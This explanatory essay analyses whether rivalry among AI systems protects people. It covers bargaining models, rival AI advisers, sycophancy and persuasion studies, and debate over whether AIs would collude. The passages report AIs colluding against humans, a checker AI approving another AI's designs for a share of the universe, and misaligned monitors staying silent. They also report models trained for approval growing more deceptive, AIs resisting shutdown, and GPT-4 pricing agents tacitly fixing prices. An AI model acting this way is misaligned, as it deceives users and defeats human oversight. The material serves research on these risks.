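| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.39 |

The option to leave is worth the difference between the two share columns, which is about half of all resources when θ is 0.4 but only about a fiftieth when θ is 0.9. As Mohseni puts it, competition sets the price of what humans supply but does not create demand for it. If the AIs are copies of one model, or one developer runs them all, they may bargain as a single party, leaving humans with the share in the first column.

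The result also requires that 1 − θ be at least *x̄*, the minimum share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure working. Suppose *x̄* is 0.15 and θ is 0.9. An AI that gave humans 0.15 would keep 0.85, less than the 0.9 it could produce alone. No AI would bid, so humans would get only their disagreement point.

The numbers depend heavily on *s*. If AI made resources 20 times as productive in human hands, the baseline share would fall to 0.05, and even an AI with θ at 0.9 could leave people better off than before. But once θ reaches 1, no value of *s* makes people better off, because an AI that gains nothing from people will pay them nothing. The model covers only competition for human work and cooperation. Competition between AIs to give people good advice would need a different model.

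### Why replaceable people gain less

The bidding result assumes that humanity acts as one party that can take its cooperation elsewhere. Real people would compete with one another, so Mohseni also considers several identical human groups, any of which could supply what an AI needs.

Suppose the AI would pay up to 60 for this help, and each group would have 20 if it got no deal. If one group asks for 50, another can win the work by asking for 45, and the first will then ask for 40. The asking price falls to 20, so the groups gain nothing from the bargain. This is true however much the AI depends on the work, because it does not depend on any particular group.

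The groups could agree not to undercut one another, but they would face the same temptation to cheat as the rulers. By the condition for rulers, a million separate workers would need a discount factor of at least 0.999999 to sustain such a pact. In practice, unions and professions rely on laws, licences and social pressure to hold their members together.

The two results are opposite because each model allows competition on only one side. In one, several AIs compete for a single humanity, and in the other, several human groups compete for a single AI. With many parties on both sides, the outcome would depend on which side was scarcer. In Domar's account of serfdom, landlords bid rents down because there was more land than people to work it. Human workers would be in a similarly good position if AIs wanted more work than people could supply, and in a much worse one if they wanted less.

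In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5% of the population controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as chips. This elite stays above its pre-AI baseline until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI does not care about humans at all. The rest of the population falls below its baseline at a much lower θ, unless the AI cares a great deal about people. Mohseni notes that this gap comes from assuming that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. That assumption is reasonable for people who are easy to replace.

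### AIs that want little, and people who can do damage

Mohseni discusses a 2024 essay by Matthew Barnett, who argued that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. This objection is serious because an AI with modest goals may have no reason to take what people need. If it could reach its goals without touching human land or energy, people's disagreement point would stay where it was before AI.

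In the reply, Mohseni first calculates how much an AI would have to care about people to leave them enough. This is expressed as α, the weight from 0 to 1 that the AI puts on human welfare relative to its own goal. If θ is 1 and the baseline share is 0.2, an AI with a capability of 10 needs an α of at least 0.76, and one with a capability of 1,000 needs at least 0.997. The required α approaches 1 as capability grows because a more capable AI sacrifices more of its own goal for every unit it leaves to humans.

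But this holds only if the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing as it becomes more capable. Mohseni solved the model for thousands of combinations of assumptions. When independence, the AI's bargaining power and the harm to humans from failed bargaining were all high, the median α that humans needed was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, and 0.51 if it did not. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and don't predict which kind of AI anyone will build. Mohseni accepts Barnett's argument for people who care only about consumption. People who also want the power to correct the AI would need it to care enough to accept correction.

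A person looking for refuge might need only one generous AI among many, but generosity slows an AI's growth. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 8% because it gives part of its income to humans. After a century the generous AI would hold about 14% of their combined resources. Mohseni similarly proves that when AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, the human share eventually falls to the baseline or below if even one AI with resources cares too little.

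Penalties can prevent this. If generous AIs leave humans a share of 0.2, and a selfish one loses half its resources whenever it is caught, then catching it at least 40% of the time removes its advantage. Mohseni counts customers leaving a selfish AI as one such penalty, so exit would help generous AIs survive. But losing customers harms an AI only if it needs them, so this penalty also weakens as θ rises.

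Humans can also gain leverage from the damage they could do. Let γ be the output an AI would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of its maximum. The share it would give up to avoid conflict can then rise from 1 − θ to nearly 1 − θ + γ. With θ at 0.9 and a baseline share of 0.2, humans need γ above 0.1. If they can destroy 15 units of output when the AI can produce 100, γ is 0.15, which is enough. If the AI grows until it can produce 1,000 and humans can still destroy only 15, γ falls to 0.015, which is too little.

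Threats of this kind are dangerous, and they work only if the AI believes that people would carry them out. They also give the AI a reason to disarm people or do without them, whereas the printer's ability to leave gave A no reason to want her gone.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have a standard reply to the fear that machines will make people worthless, and the economics writer Noah Smith applies it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than humans at every task, but argues that computing power will always be limited, so using it for one job means giving up another.

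In his example, a given amount of computing power can do $1,000 of work in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same hour. Together they still produce the most, $2,200, when the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. The human has a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning she gives up less by practising it than the AI would.

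In Mohseni's terms, the AI produces $2,000 without her and $2,200 with her, so θ is about 0.91. The most anyone would pay her is the remaining $200, or 9% of the total. Comparative advantage therefore shows that θ is below 1, but not that 1 − θ is large enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about wages and adds that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

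The most important condition, which Smith identifies, is that comparative advantage protects people only if the amount of AI is limited by something people don't need. People can live without computer chips, so a shortage of chips leaves work for them. But they need energy and land, and if AI's owners could always turn more energy into more AI, they might bid energy prices so high that people could not afford food. Something similar happened to horses, which could still pull things after motor vehicles arrived but took up urban land and human labour that had become more valuable for other uses.

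Smith thinks chips are likely to remain a tighter constraint than energy, because the cost of a chip factory has been doubling about every four years while energy prices have barely changed. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he was describing a possibility and called for some kind of limit on how much land and energy data centres may use. The protection he describes for workers depends partly on governments imposing such a limit, and therefore on political voice as well as the market.

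### Law and property rights

People who can no longer sell their work might live on what they own. In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to offer and mainly wants neighbours who respect property. Hanson argued that if robots kept the peace with us using the same law they used among themselves, our "retirement income" could buy a comfortable life in a very rich world.

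This idea requires only that AIs need the law to deal with one another, and that making an exception for humans would put that law at risk. Its attraction is that AIs don't have to care about people or need them. *The case for AI property rights* supports the idea by arguing that property is safe mainly because of the logic of coordination, rather than because people naturally respect it. The essay's example is Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation, and concluded that violating other people's rights endangers one's own.

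But legal systems have often excluded a particular group while protecting everybody else. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants who had lent them money could not recover it and grew reluctant to trade with Portugal. This severely damaged trade, as coordination theory would predict, but the Inquisition carried on. Retired people are also safer than humans would be among AIs, because they can vote and many have children. Most workers also expect to grow old themselves, which gives them a reason to protect pensions that an AI does not have.

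Mohseni objects that someone must enforce the law. Once humans have no leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI, whose attitude to humans then matters, or a constraint built into the AIs, which is a form of alignment. The objection is strong if one enforcer is powerful enough to rewrite the rules, but weaker if many AIs of similar strength enforce the law on one another, since each might resist a change that could later be used against it. They could still agree to take property only from humans and divide it among themselves.

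The Portuguese case comes from a footnote by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who want to give AIs some of the rights that companies already have. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) starts from current law, under which AI systems are property. The owner of a misaligned AI has good reason to shut it down or reprogram it, and the AI has good reason to resist. In their model, each side does best by attacking first, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace.

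A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack there would be nobody left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, each leaving both sides slightly better off. Destroying the other side would mean giving up all future trades. In their illustrative example, the two sides' highest possible combined total rises from 6,000 without contracts to 10,000 with them. Peace still requires trust, because each side will want to attack if it expects the other to.

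Such rights might make exit possible where it is not today. If an AI could sign its own contracts, a person could take her business to it without going through the company that owns it. However, the model treats all AIs as one player and all humans as another, so it does not show what rivalry among AIs would add. Salib and Goldstein also exclude systems powerful enough to defeat humanity reliably, and concede that the rights will do little good if human comparative advantage runs out. They therefore agree with Mohseni that trade stops protecting people once AIs gain nothing from it, but they are more hopeful that this point is far off, because AIs short of chips might benefit from human work indefinitely.

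### Institutions that need people

Human institutions might lose their reasons to treat people well long before any AI bargained with humanity. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work and thought. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have been around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. A state that needs taxpayers, skilled workers and soldiers has reasons to educate people and keep them reasonably content, even if its rulers don't care about them.

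If AI does more of this work, the second route weakens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the first to weaken with it. People with little income have little influence as consumers, and strikes achieve nothing if machines can replace the strikers. Before a government orders police and soldiers to fire on a crowd like the one in Leipzig in 1989, it must consider that they might refuse. An automated force might not refuse. All of this could happen without an AI seizing power, because companies and governments have their own reasons to adopt systems that work better and cost less.

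Governments that live on their citizens' taxes need those citizens to be productive and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this relationship would reverse if the economy no longer protected people and the state stepped in, for instance by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, because citizens would then depend on the government.

Their main real-world comparison is with rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because Norway became a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its citizens and depends on their work. Good institutions can apparently survive a windfall, but there is no example to show whether they would survive if people's work were worth nothing.

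*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a mechanism but does not measure how far it has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because people who noticed they were losing leverage could use what remained to slow the process or demand lasting guarantees.

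Rivalry between states would make this harder. Europe's rulers competed for skilled people because they made their states richer and stronger. If AI systems can do that better than people can, the same competition gives each government a reason to replace people before its rivals do. Citizens could still move to another country, but its government would need them no more than their old one did.

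## Models and simulations of choosing among misaligned AIs

People also rely on AIs for information, and an AI that doesn't need human work may still have goals that depend on what people decide. Suppose a patient asks an AI which of two drugs to take. The AI has more information than she does, but its maker sells one of the drugs. She cannot check its advice, though she can turn to a rival's AI. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that under certain conditions, being able to choose between rival AIs serves her almost as well as having an AI whose goals exactly match hers.

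In Collina and colleagues' model, a user must choose an action, and the best one depends on facts that the AIs know but she does not. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its AI will respond to anything she might say. In practice, it does this by training and releasing a model. The user learns the rules, talks to the AIs and acts. She and each AI then receive a payoff between 0 and 1 that depends on her action and the facts, so the providers compete to influence what she does. The researchers mostly treat the providers as companies, but they note that AIs training other AIs could play the same role.

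None of the AIs has to share the user's goals. The proofs need only the convex hull condition, which requires some weighted mix of the AIs' goals to come close to hers. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff from action *a* when the facts are *y*, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) the payoff of AI *i*. The condition holds with error ε if there are weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every *a* and *y*

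|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

The constant is harmless, because adding the same amount to all of an AI's payoffs does not change what it prefers.

### Two drug makers

Suppose treatment A is worth 0.6 to the patient and treatment B is worth 0.5. Maker 1 sells A, and its AI values A at 0.8 and B at 0.3. Maker 2 sells B, and its AI values A at 0.4 and B at 0.7. The two AIs' valuations average 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, the same as the patient's, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

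Competition matters only if the patient lacks some information. Suppose half of all patients are like this one, and B is better for the other half. Patients don't know which kind they are, but the AIs can tell.

| Kind of patient | Treatment taken | Worth to patient | Worth to maker 1's AI | Worth to maker 2's AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does better on A | A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Does better on A | B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
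| Does better on B | A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Does better on B | B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the patient relies on maker 1's AI and it recommends A to everyone, she gets 0.55 on average, maker 1's AI gets 0.75 and maker 2's gets 0.35. Maker 2 can win her over by committing its AI to tell every patient the truth. She and maker 2's AI then each get 0.6. Maker 1 cannot win her back with slanted advice, because no advice is better for her than the truth.

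The general proof uses the same reasoning. The patient's payoff is always the average of the two AIs' payoffs. If she gets less than 0.6, at least one of the AIs must also get less than 0.6, and that AI would gain by becoming honest.

If both AIs instead have maker 2's valuation, perhaps because one company has bought the other, any weighted average of their valuations is still 0.4 and 0.7, so no choice of weights can match the first patient's ranking of A above B. The closest fit has an error of 0.2. Both AIs now recommend B to everyone and get 0.75 on average. An AI that became honest would win the patient but get only 0.6, so neither becomes honest. Switching suppliers therefore doesn't change the recommendation she gets.

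The biases cancelled in the first case because each treatment had a seller. Suppose rest would be worth 0.7 to the patient but only 0.2 to either AI, because nobody makes money from it. Every mix of the original two AIs would then rank rest last, although it is the best option for the patient.

### Three theorems

Each theorem compares the user's payoff with what she could get from a single AI that fully shared her goals. The results hold in every Nash equilibrium, meaning any set of conversation rules in which no provider can gain by changing only its own.

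In the first theorem, the user talks to all the AIs before she acts. The theorem assumes that a perfectly aligned AI could lead her to exactly the right action, for instance because its messages can convey everything it knows. Her payoff is then at least the benchmark minus 2ε.

The second theorem requires less of the user. She honestly reports how good each action seems to her as the conversation goes on, then chooses with some randomness, favouring the actions that look better. She only has to learn roughly what each action is worth, but the theorem assumes that her information and the AIs' information overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful. The guarantee is also weaker, because it subtracts further terms for her randomness and her errors. By the paper's formulas, she could need 600 trillion rounds of conversation to be 99% sure that her estimates for two actions are within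 0.1 of the truth. This is a worst case, and real conversations may settle in a few rounds, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

The third theorem is the closest to exit. The user tests all the AIs, then deals only with the one that gives her the best average payoff. An employer does much the same when it signs a contract with one supplier after a trial period. Her payoff is again at least the benchmark minus 2ε, and the theorem needs no assumption about how information is distributed or how much an aligned AI could teach her. If the benchmark is 0.6 and ε is 0.02, she gets at least 0.56. But if both drug makers' AIs favour B, ε is 0.2 and the theorem guarantees only 0.2, which is useless because even the wrong treatment gives her 0.5.

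Having several biased advisers is enough only if they respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with the example of a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor wants convictions, with a slight preference for convicting the guilty, and the defence lawyer wants acquittals, with a slight preference for acquitting the innocent. Their payoffs add up to the judge's.

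Suppose each lawyer acts as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor says "guilty" every time. The defence says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones, which is just honest enough for the judge to listen. The judge's average payoff is 5/3, the same as if she ignored both lawyers and convicted everyone. She would average 2 if she knew the truth. A prosecutor who noticed what the defence was doing could double his average payoff by telling the truth.

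### How well mixes of models match people

One reason to expect the convex hull condition to hold is that developers may all aim at the user's goals and miss in different directions. If the misses are random and independent, they tend to cancel. Collina and colleagues derive how many AIs would be enough for a plain average to come within ε with probability 1 − δ:

*k* > [ln(2 × actions × possible states of the facts) − ln δ] / (2ε²)

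With 10 actions, 100 possible states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 530 AIs. Fewer might be enough with better-chosen weights, but people can choose among only a handful of leading developers.

To test the condition, the team had GPT-4.1-mini judge 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS collection, using a prompt that described an everyday person with common sense. These judgements stood in for the user's. A related model then wrote 100 variants of the prompt, and each variant served as a slightly misaligned AI. The best mix of all 100 had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single variant, so the typical error was about 31% lower.

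In the second test, the variants rated films from the MovieLens database, and the target was real viewers' average rating. The best mix cut the squared error by 71% when the weights had to add up to 1, and by about 75% when they only had to be non-negative. The results were similar when the team replaced the rephrased prompts with six different characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films, and variants of each.

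These results are encouraging, but the theorems require a small error for every action and every state of the facts, while the experiments measured the average error. The ETHICS test is also easy, because the same model plays both the user and all of the AIs. On MovieLens, the plain average of the variants did worse than the best single variant. Independent random errors would have cancelled out, so the variants probably shared a bias. The theorems apply even if nobody works out the right weights, but such weights must exist, and they cannot remove a bias that every AI has to the same degree.

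The third test used OpinionQA, a set of American opinion-poll questions with answers from real people and nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen people in each of four surveys, the best weighted mix of models, with no negative weights, matched a person's answers better than any single model did. Adding models generally improved the fit.

Other studies suggest that AIs from different companies are less varied than one might expect from their number. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces the typical error by 42% if their errors are independent, but by only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.77. Even with an unlimited number of forecasts correlated this strongly, the reduction would be only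 12%.

These mistakes were about facts, but the condition concerns goals. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) comes closer to testing the condition because it measures models' biases between pairs of opinions. Most models leaned the same way, although those from different companies agreed less than those from the same family. Models can agree about most things and still satisfy the condition, as long as their remaining biases pull in different directions, as the drug makers' do.

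### The simulated market

Collina and colleagues also simulated the game in which the user picks one AI. They used small tables of payoffs, most of them invented and one based on MovieLens, with up to five or six AIs. Each AI began with the advice it would give if it had no rivals, and the user chose the one that served her best. The others then took turns making offers. An offer counted only if it was better for the user than her current AI's advice and also better for the AI making it. The simulation ended when no AI could make such an offer.

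The user's payoff never fell below the level the theorem guarantees and usually exceeded it. In most cases, moving from one AI to two helped her considerably. The conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition did not always help when the convex hull condition failed.

The simulations suggest that simple bidding can reach a good outcome in a small market. Real conversations allow far more strategies, and the paper acknowledges that equilibria are hard to compute even in games simpler than the one it studies. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which studies a single misaligned AI, likewise calls broad claims about equilibria among several persuaders "delicate".

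### Judging a better-informed adviser

In these theorems, the user knows how well each AI would serve her on average. Real users have to find this out, and the AI they are judging may know far more about the subject than they do.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can do this. Participants answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. For some, this was an AI that always argued for the right answer, and for others, an AI that always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the helpful AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, but the difference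 was not reliable.

Each participant dealt with only one AI adviser, so the experiment did not test how well people choose between rivals. But it makes the third theorem look much less reassuring where feedback is slow or missing. A patient who takes drug A can see how she feels on it, but not how she would have felt on drug B. A regulator, a consumer group or an employer with thousands of past cases could run a proper trial, and individuals might do better to rely on its findings than on their own impressions.

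In the same experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, which suggests that AIs might compete by pleasing people instead of helping them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) supports this worry. Across its two experiments, 1,604 people discussed personal disputes with an AI. People trusted flattering AIs more, but these AIs also made them surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

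Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found more reason for optimism. They gave 1,500 participants decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Their ordinary chatbot was flattering, offering 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. Even so, it moved people with opposite inclinations closer together and improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer. When the researchers made the chatbot more flattering, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. A comparison with 102 other models from 17 companies showed no trend towards more flattery.

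The two studies can both be right, because people may like a little flattery but dislike a lot, and a quarrel with a friend probably invites more flattery than an investment decision does. Neither study let people move freely between rival AIs for months, which would be the best test of where competition leads.

Competition for approval can also make AIs less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) told two small language models to stay truthful and trained them to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The figures below compare the models before training with the same models after training on the audience's choices and comments.

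| Task and model | Contests won against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in most of the tests but fell in the last one. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. These audiences chose the message that sounded best and never found out whether the product worked. Honesty wins in the theorems because the user there chooses by results.

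The danger grows as AIs become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that AI is now more persuasive than people with proven skill or long professional experience. But covert influence seems harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued against users' opinions on universal basic income whenever it could without arousing suspicion. After eight weeks it had moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. If an AI must argue openly to have much effect, its users have a better chance of noticing and leaving.

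### Promises and pacts

The theorems also assume that providers keep their commitments. In the drug example, maker 2 might run an honest AI until the patient has signed up, then quietly change it to recommend B to everyone. Its AI would get 0.75 instead of 0.6. An AI that could recognise a trial might do the same without any change to the model. A patient could protect herself by continuing to test the AI and leaving if it got worse, but only if her switching cost was low.

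Collina and colleagues think commitment describes fairly well the models that companies train at great expense and then leave fixed. It fits less well for agents that remember past sessions and change over time. They suggest such agents may require a theory of "cheap talk", in which neither side can commit in advance.

A Nash equilibrium also guarantees only that no provider gains by changing its behavior alone, so the theorems do not cover providers that act together. A pact between the two drug makers would not necessarily hurt the patient. If they pooled their AIs' payoffs and weighted them equally, they would do best by telling her the truth, because the average of their payoffs is hers. But if A were the more profitable drug, the pact might give maker 1's payoffs three times the weight of maker 2's. Treatment A would then score 0.7 and treatment B 0.4 for patients who do better on A,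 and 0.6 and 0.5 for those who do better on B. The makers would recommend A to everyone and share the proceeds. This example does not show whether AIs would form such pacts.

The AIs in the model gain from what the user does, not from being chosen. Maker 2's AI gains just as much if she takes B on maker 1's advice. An AI with no stake in what she did would have no reason to compete for her, much as an AI that no longer needed human work would stop bidding for it. A company that earns its money from subscriptions does gain from being chosen, so it has a more direct reason to serve her well if she can judge the results, and to flatter her if she cannot.

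### Many users and private knowledge

The original model has a single user. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend it to many users with different goals. They find that the outcome depends largely on whether a provider can treat each user differently. If it can, competition works separately for each user, and under a version of the convex hull condition, everyone does nearly as well as with an aligned AI.

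If every user gets the same AI, as with a model that anyone can download, competition can fail completely. Suppose two companies know a fact that would help two users. Company 1 wants to tell the first user but cares twice as much about keeping it from the second, and company 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. Anything an AI reveals to one user it also reveals to the other. Neither company gains by speaking up, so both stay quiet and the users learn nothing. A stricter condition, that each company's goals are a mix of the users' goals, can restore the guarantee. Even then, one new user whom a provider wants to keep ignorant can remove it for the others. So someone who avoids giving an AI any personal information may also be giving up the stronger protection.

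The extension also allows the AIs to know different things, but its guarantee covers only what all the relevant providers know. If only maker 1 has the trial data on drug A's side effects, maker 2 cannot win the patient by offering to reveal it, so maker 1 can keep it secret. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) studies a related problem in which each persuader sees a different part of the truth, like professors who each recommend their own student for the same job. It gives conditions under which the decision-maker can still get the best possible result.

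Some people are also harder to match than others. In the extension's tests on OpinionQA, adding models to the mix improved the fit to different groups' answers, but "very conservative" respondents were consistently the hardest ideological group to match. Errors for the hardest groups were 5–20% above the average for their category. Vanini could find no prince who shared his atheism, and a person whose values are missing from every available AI would be in a similar position, however many companies competed for her.

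## Whether competing AI systems stay rivals

These guarantees assume that each AI, or its maker, acts for itself. If the AIs could agree on terms and keep to them, a person who switched between them would be no safer than a professor who left Prussia for Hanover under the Carlsbad Decrees, which applied in both states. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Some expect advanced AIs to bargain more easily with one another than with people, and to leave people out of the deal. Others think designers can prevent collusion by using varied systems with separate tasks and incentives.

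### Why AIs might combine

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thinks the natural outcome is that they "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

His reason has to do with trust. A promise is worth little unless the other party can tell whether you will keep it. People judge this by reputation and fall back on the courts. Two superintelligences might instead examine each other's code, or reason about what it probably contains, to work out whether the other would keep a bargain. People could not follow that reasoning, so they could not take part in such bargains.

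In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips checks designs by another AI, which secretly wants to make staples. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, it approves the designs, and the people who set one AI to watch the other gain nothing.

Two AIs can have reason to plot together even if they want different things. Suppose a plot has an 80% chance of giving each of them half the world's resources and a 20% chance of leaving them with nothing. If an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, the plot is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40% of the world's resources, to it. People would have to offer it more than that to make informing on its partner the better choice.

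The offer needed to persuade an AI to inform on the plot depends on how many AIs are involved and how much they want. If twenty AIs had to share the proceeds equally, each would expect only 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so an offer of 5% would be enough to persuade one of them. An AI with modest goals would accept even less. If the first 1% of the world's resources gave it 90% of all it could want, it would do better to inform in return for that 1%, because a certain 0.9 is better than an 80% chance of at most 1.

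People might have some advantage in making such offers. They have courts and a record of honouring contracts, whereas an AI plotting to overthrow the law is asking its partners to trust it after the law is gone. But people would have to judge whether an informer was telling the truth, and a superintelligent suspect might have an explanation that nobody could refute.

European history offers some support for Yudkowsky's fear. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, powers that would fight one another in 1914 agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part. But their rivalry sometimes helped outsiders. Siam, which lay between British and French colonies, kept its independence partly because neither Britain nor France wanted the other to have it.

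### Why designers might prevent it

The engineer K. Eric Drexler disputes the idea that highly capable AIs must end up on the same side. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that collusion depends on circumstances, many of which designers control. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the argument, which rests on six conditions.

| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
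|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | There are few | There are many |
| Effect of a defector | The scheme survives | The scheme fails |
| Histories and goals | They are similar | They differ or conflict |
| Communication | Any AI can reach any other | Information flows through a few limited channels |
| Decisions | AIs meet repeatedly and see what others do | Each decision stands alone and is hard to observe |
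| Knowledge of these circumstances | All the AIs share it | They do not |

Drexler proposes having several AIs compete to suggest plans while others look for faults in them. People then choose a plan, and further AIs carry it out and monitor progress. He points out that developers have ordinary reasons to work this way, since a second opinion catches honest mistakes too. They can also use fixed models that keep no memory of earlier questions, so one model cannot punish another for having exposed it.

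Just as a fugitive needs only one ruler to take him in, exposing a deception may take only one honest AI. Suppose, for illustration, that it does, and that each AI has a 0.95 probability of going along with the deception. If the AIs decide independently, the deception survives about 90% of the time with two of them (0.95²) and about 36% of the time with twenty (0.95^20). If all twenty are copies that respond alike, it survives 95% of the time.

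Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that the people designing all these barriers are less intelligent than the systems they are trying to contain. If every AI would be better off cooperating, each has a reason to look for a way around the barriers, and it might find one that nobody had thought of. Drexler's side replies that some sets of AIs would surely collude, but this does not show that every set would, even one whose members people had carefully chosen and kept separate. Drexler also denies that a system with superhuman ability must be an agent with plans for the world, since one that excels at finding flaws in bridge designs may have no use for the resources it could gain by colluding.

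The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claims that playing AIs off against one another stops working once they can reason about each other's code, so it might still work before then. Drexler wants to use AI during that period to build defences that would hold even if somebody later released a dangerous system. They disagree mainly about how long the period will last and whether people can achieve enough in it.

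AIs that monitor other AIs bring a further problem, which Mohseni has put into numbers. Suppose the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they watch, and misaligned monitors report nothing. Let *z* be the misaligned fraction of the population and *q* the chance of catching a misaligned AI when every monitor is honest. The actual chance is then *q*(1 − *z*). If aligned AIs leave humans a share *x* of their resources, and a misaligned AI loses a fraction σ of its own when a monitor catches it, misaligned AIs die out only while

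*z* < 1 − *x* / (σ*q*)

With *x* at 0.2, σ at 0.5 and *q* at 0.8, the tipping point is 0.5. If fewer than half of the AIs are misaligned, the monitors gradually eliminate the misaligned ones, but if more than half are, the misaligned AIs take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

Even if Drexler is right, people who hope to protect themselves by switching between AIs can take only limited comfort from his argument, because it concerns systems whose designers control what each one sees and whom it can talk to. In an open market, AI agents would remember past dealings, meet the same rivals repeatedly, see their prices and be able to contact them over the internet. Communication and repeated dealings, two of the six conditions, would then favour collusion, and an ordinary customer could do nothing about either.

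### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Experiments with pricing agents show what can happen in such a market. In the main experiment of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Before each round, each agent received both firms' prices from the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits. It could also leave notes for its next turn. Each agent was instructed to maximise its firm's long-run profit. Nobody suggested that it collude, it could not message the other agent, and it was not told that its rival was an AI.

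Each product cost 1 to make. Under the experiment's demand formula, two firms that each maximized their own profit in a single round would both charge about 1.47 and earn about 22. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.93, and each firm would earn about 34. But a firm whose rival charged 1.93 could earn more by cheating, making about 41 in that round if it cut its own price to 1.66.

The team ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One set reminded the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability. It produced profits close to a monopolist's, and in some runs prices were higher than a monopolist would choose. The other set mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and it led to clearly lower prices. When asked, the agents given the first set already knew that lower prices usually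 sell more, so a small change in emphasis was enough to change prices.

Fish and colleagues then looked for the cause in the agents' notes. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To check that the notes affected behaviour, the team reran part of a run after replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. Agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds, and to raise prices after a rival did. Economists expect this pattern when firms collude without discussing it.

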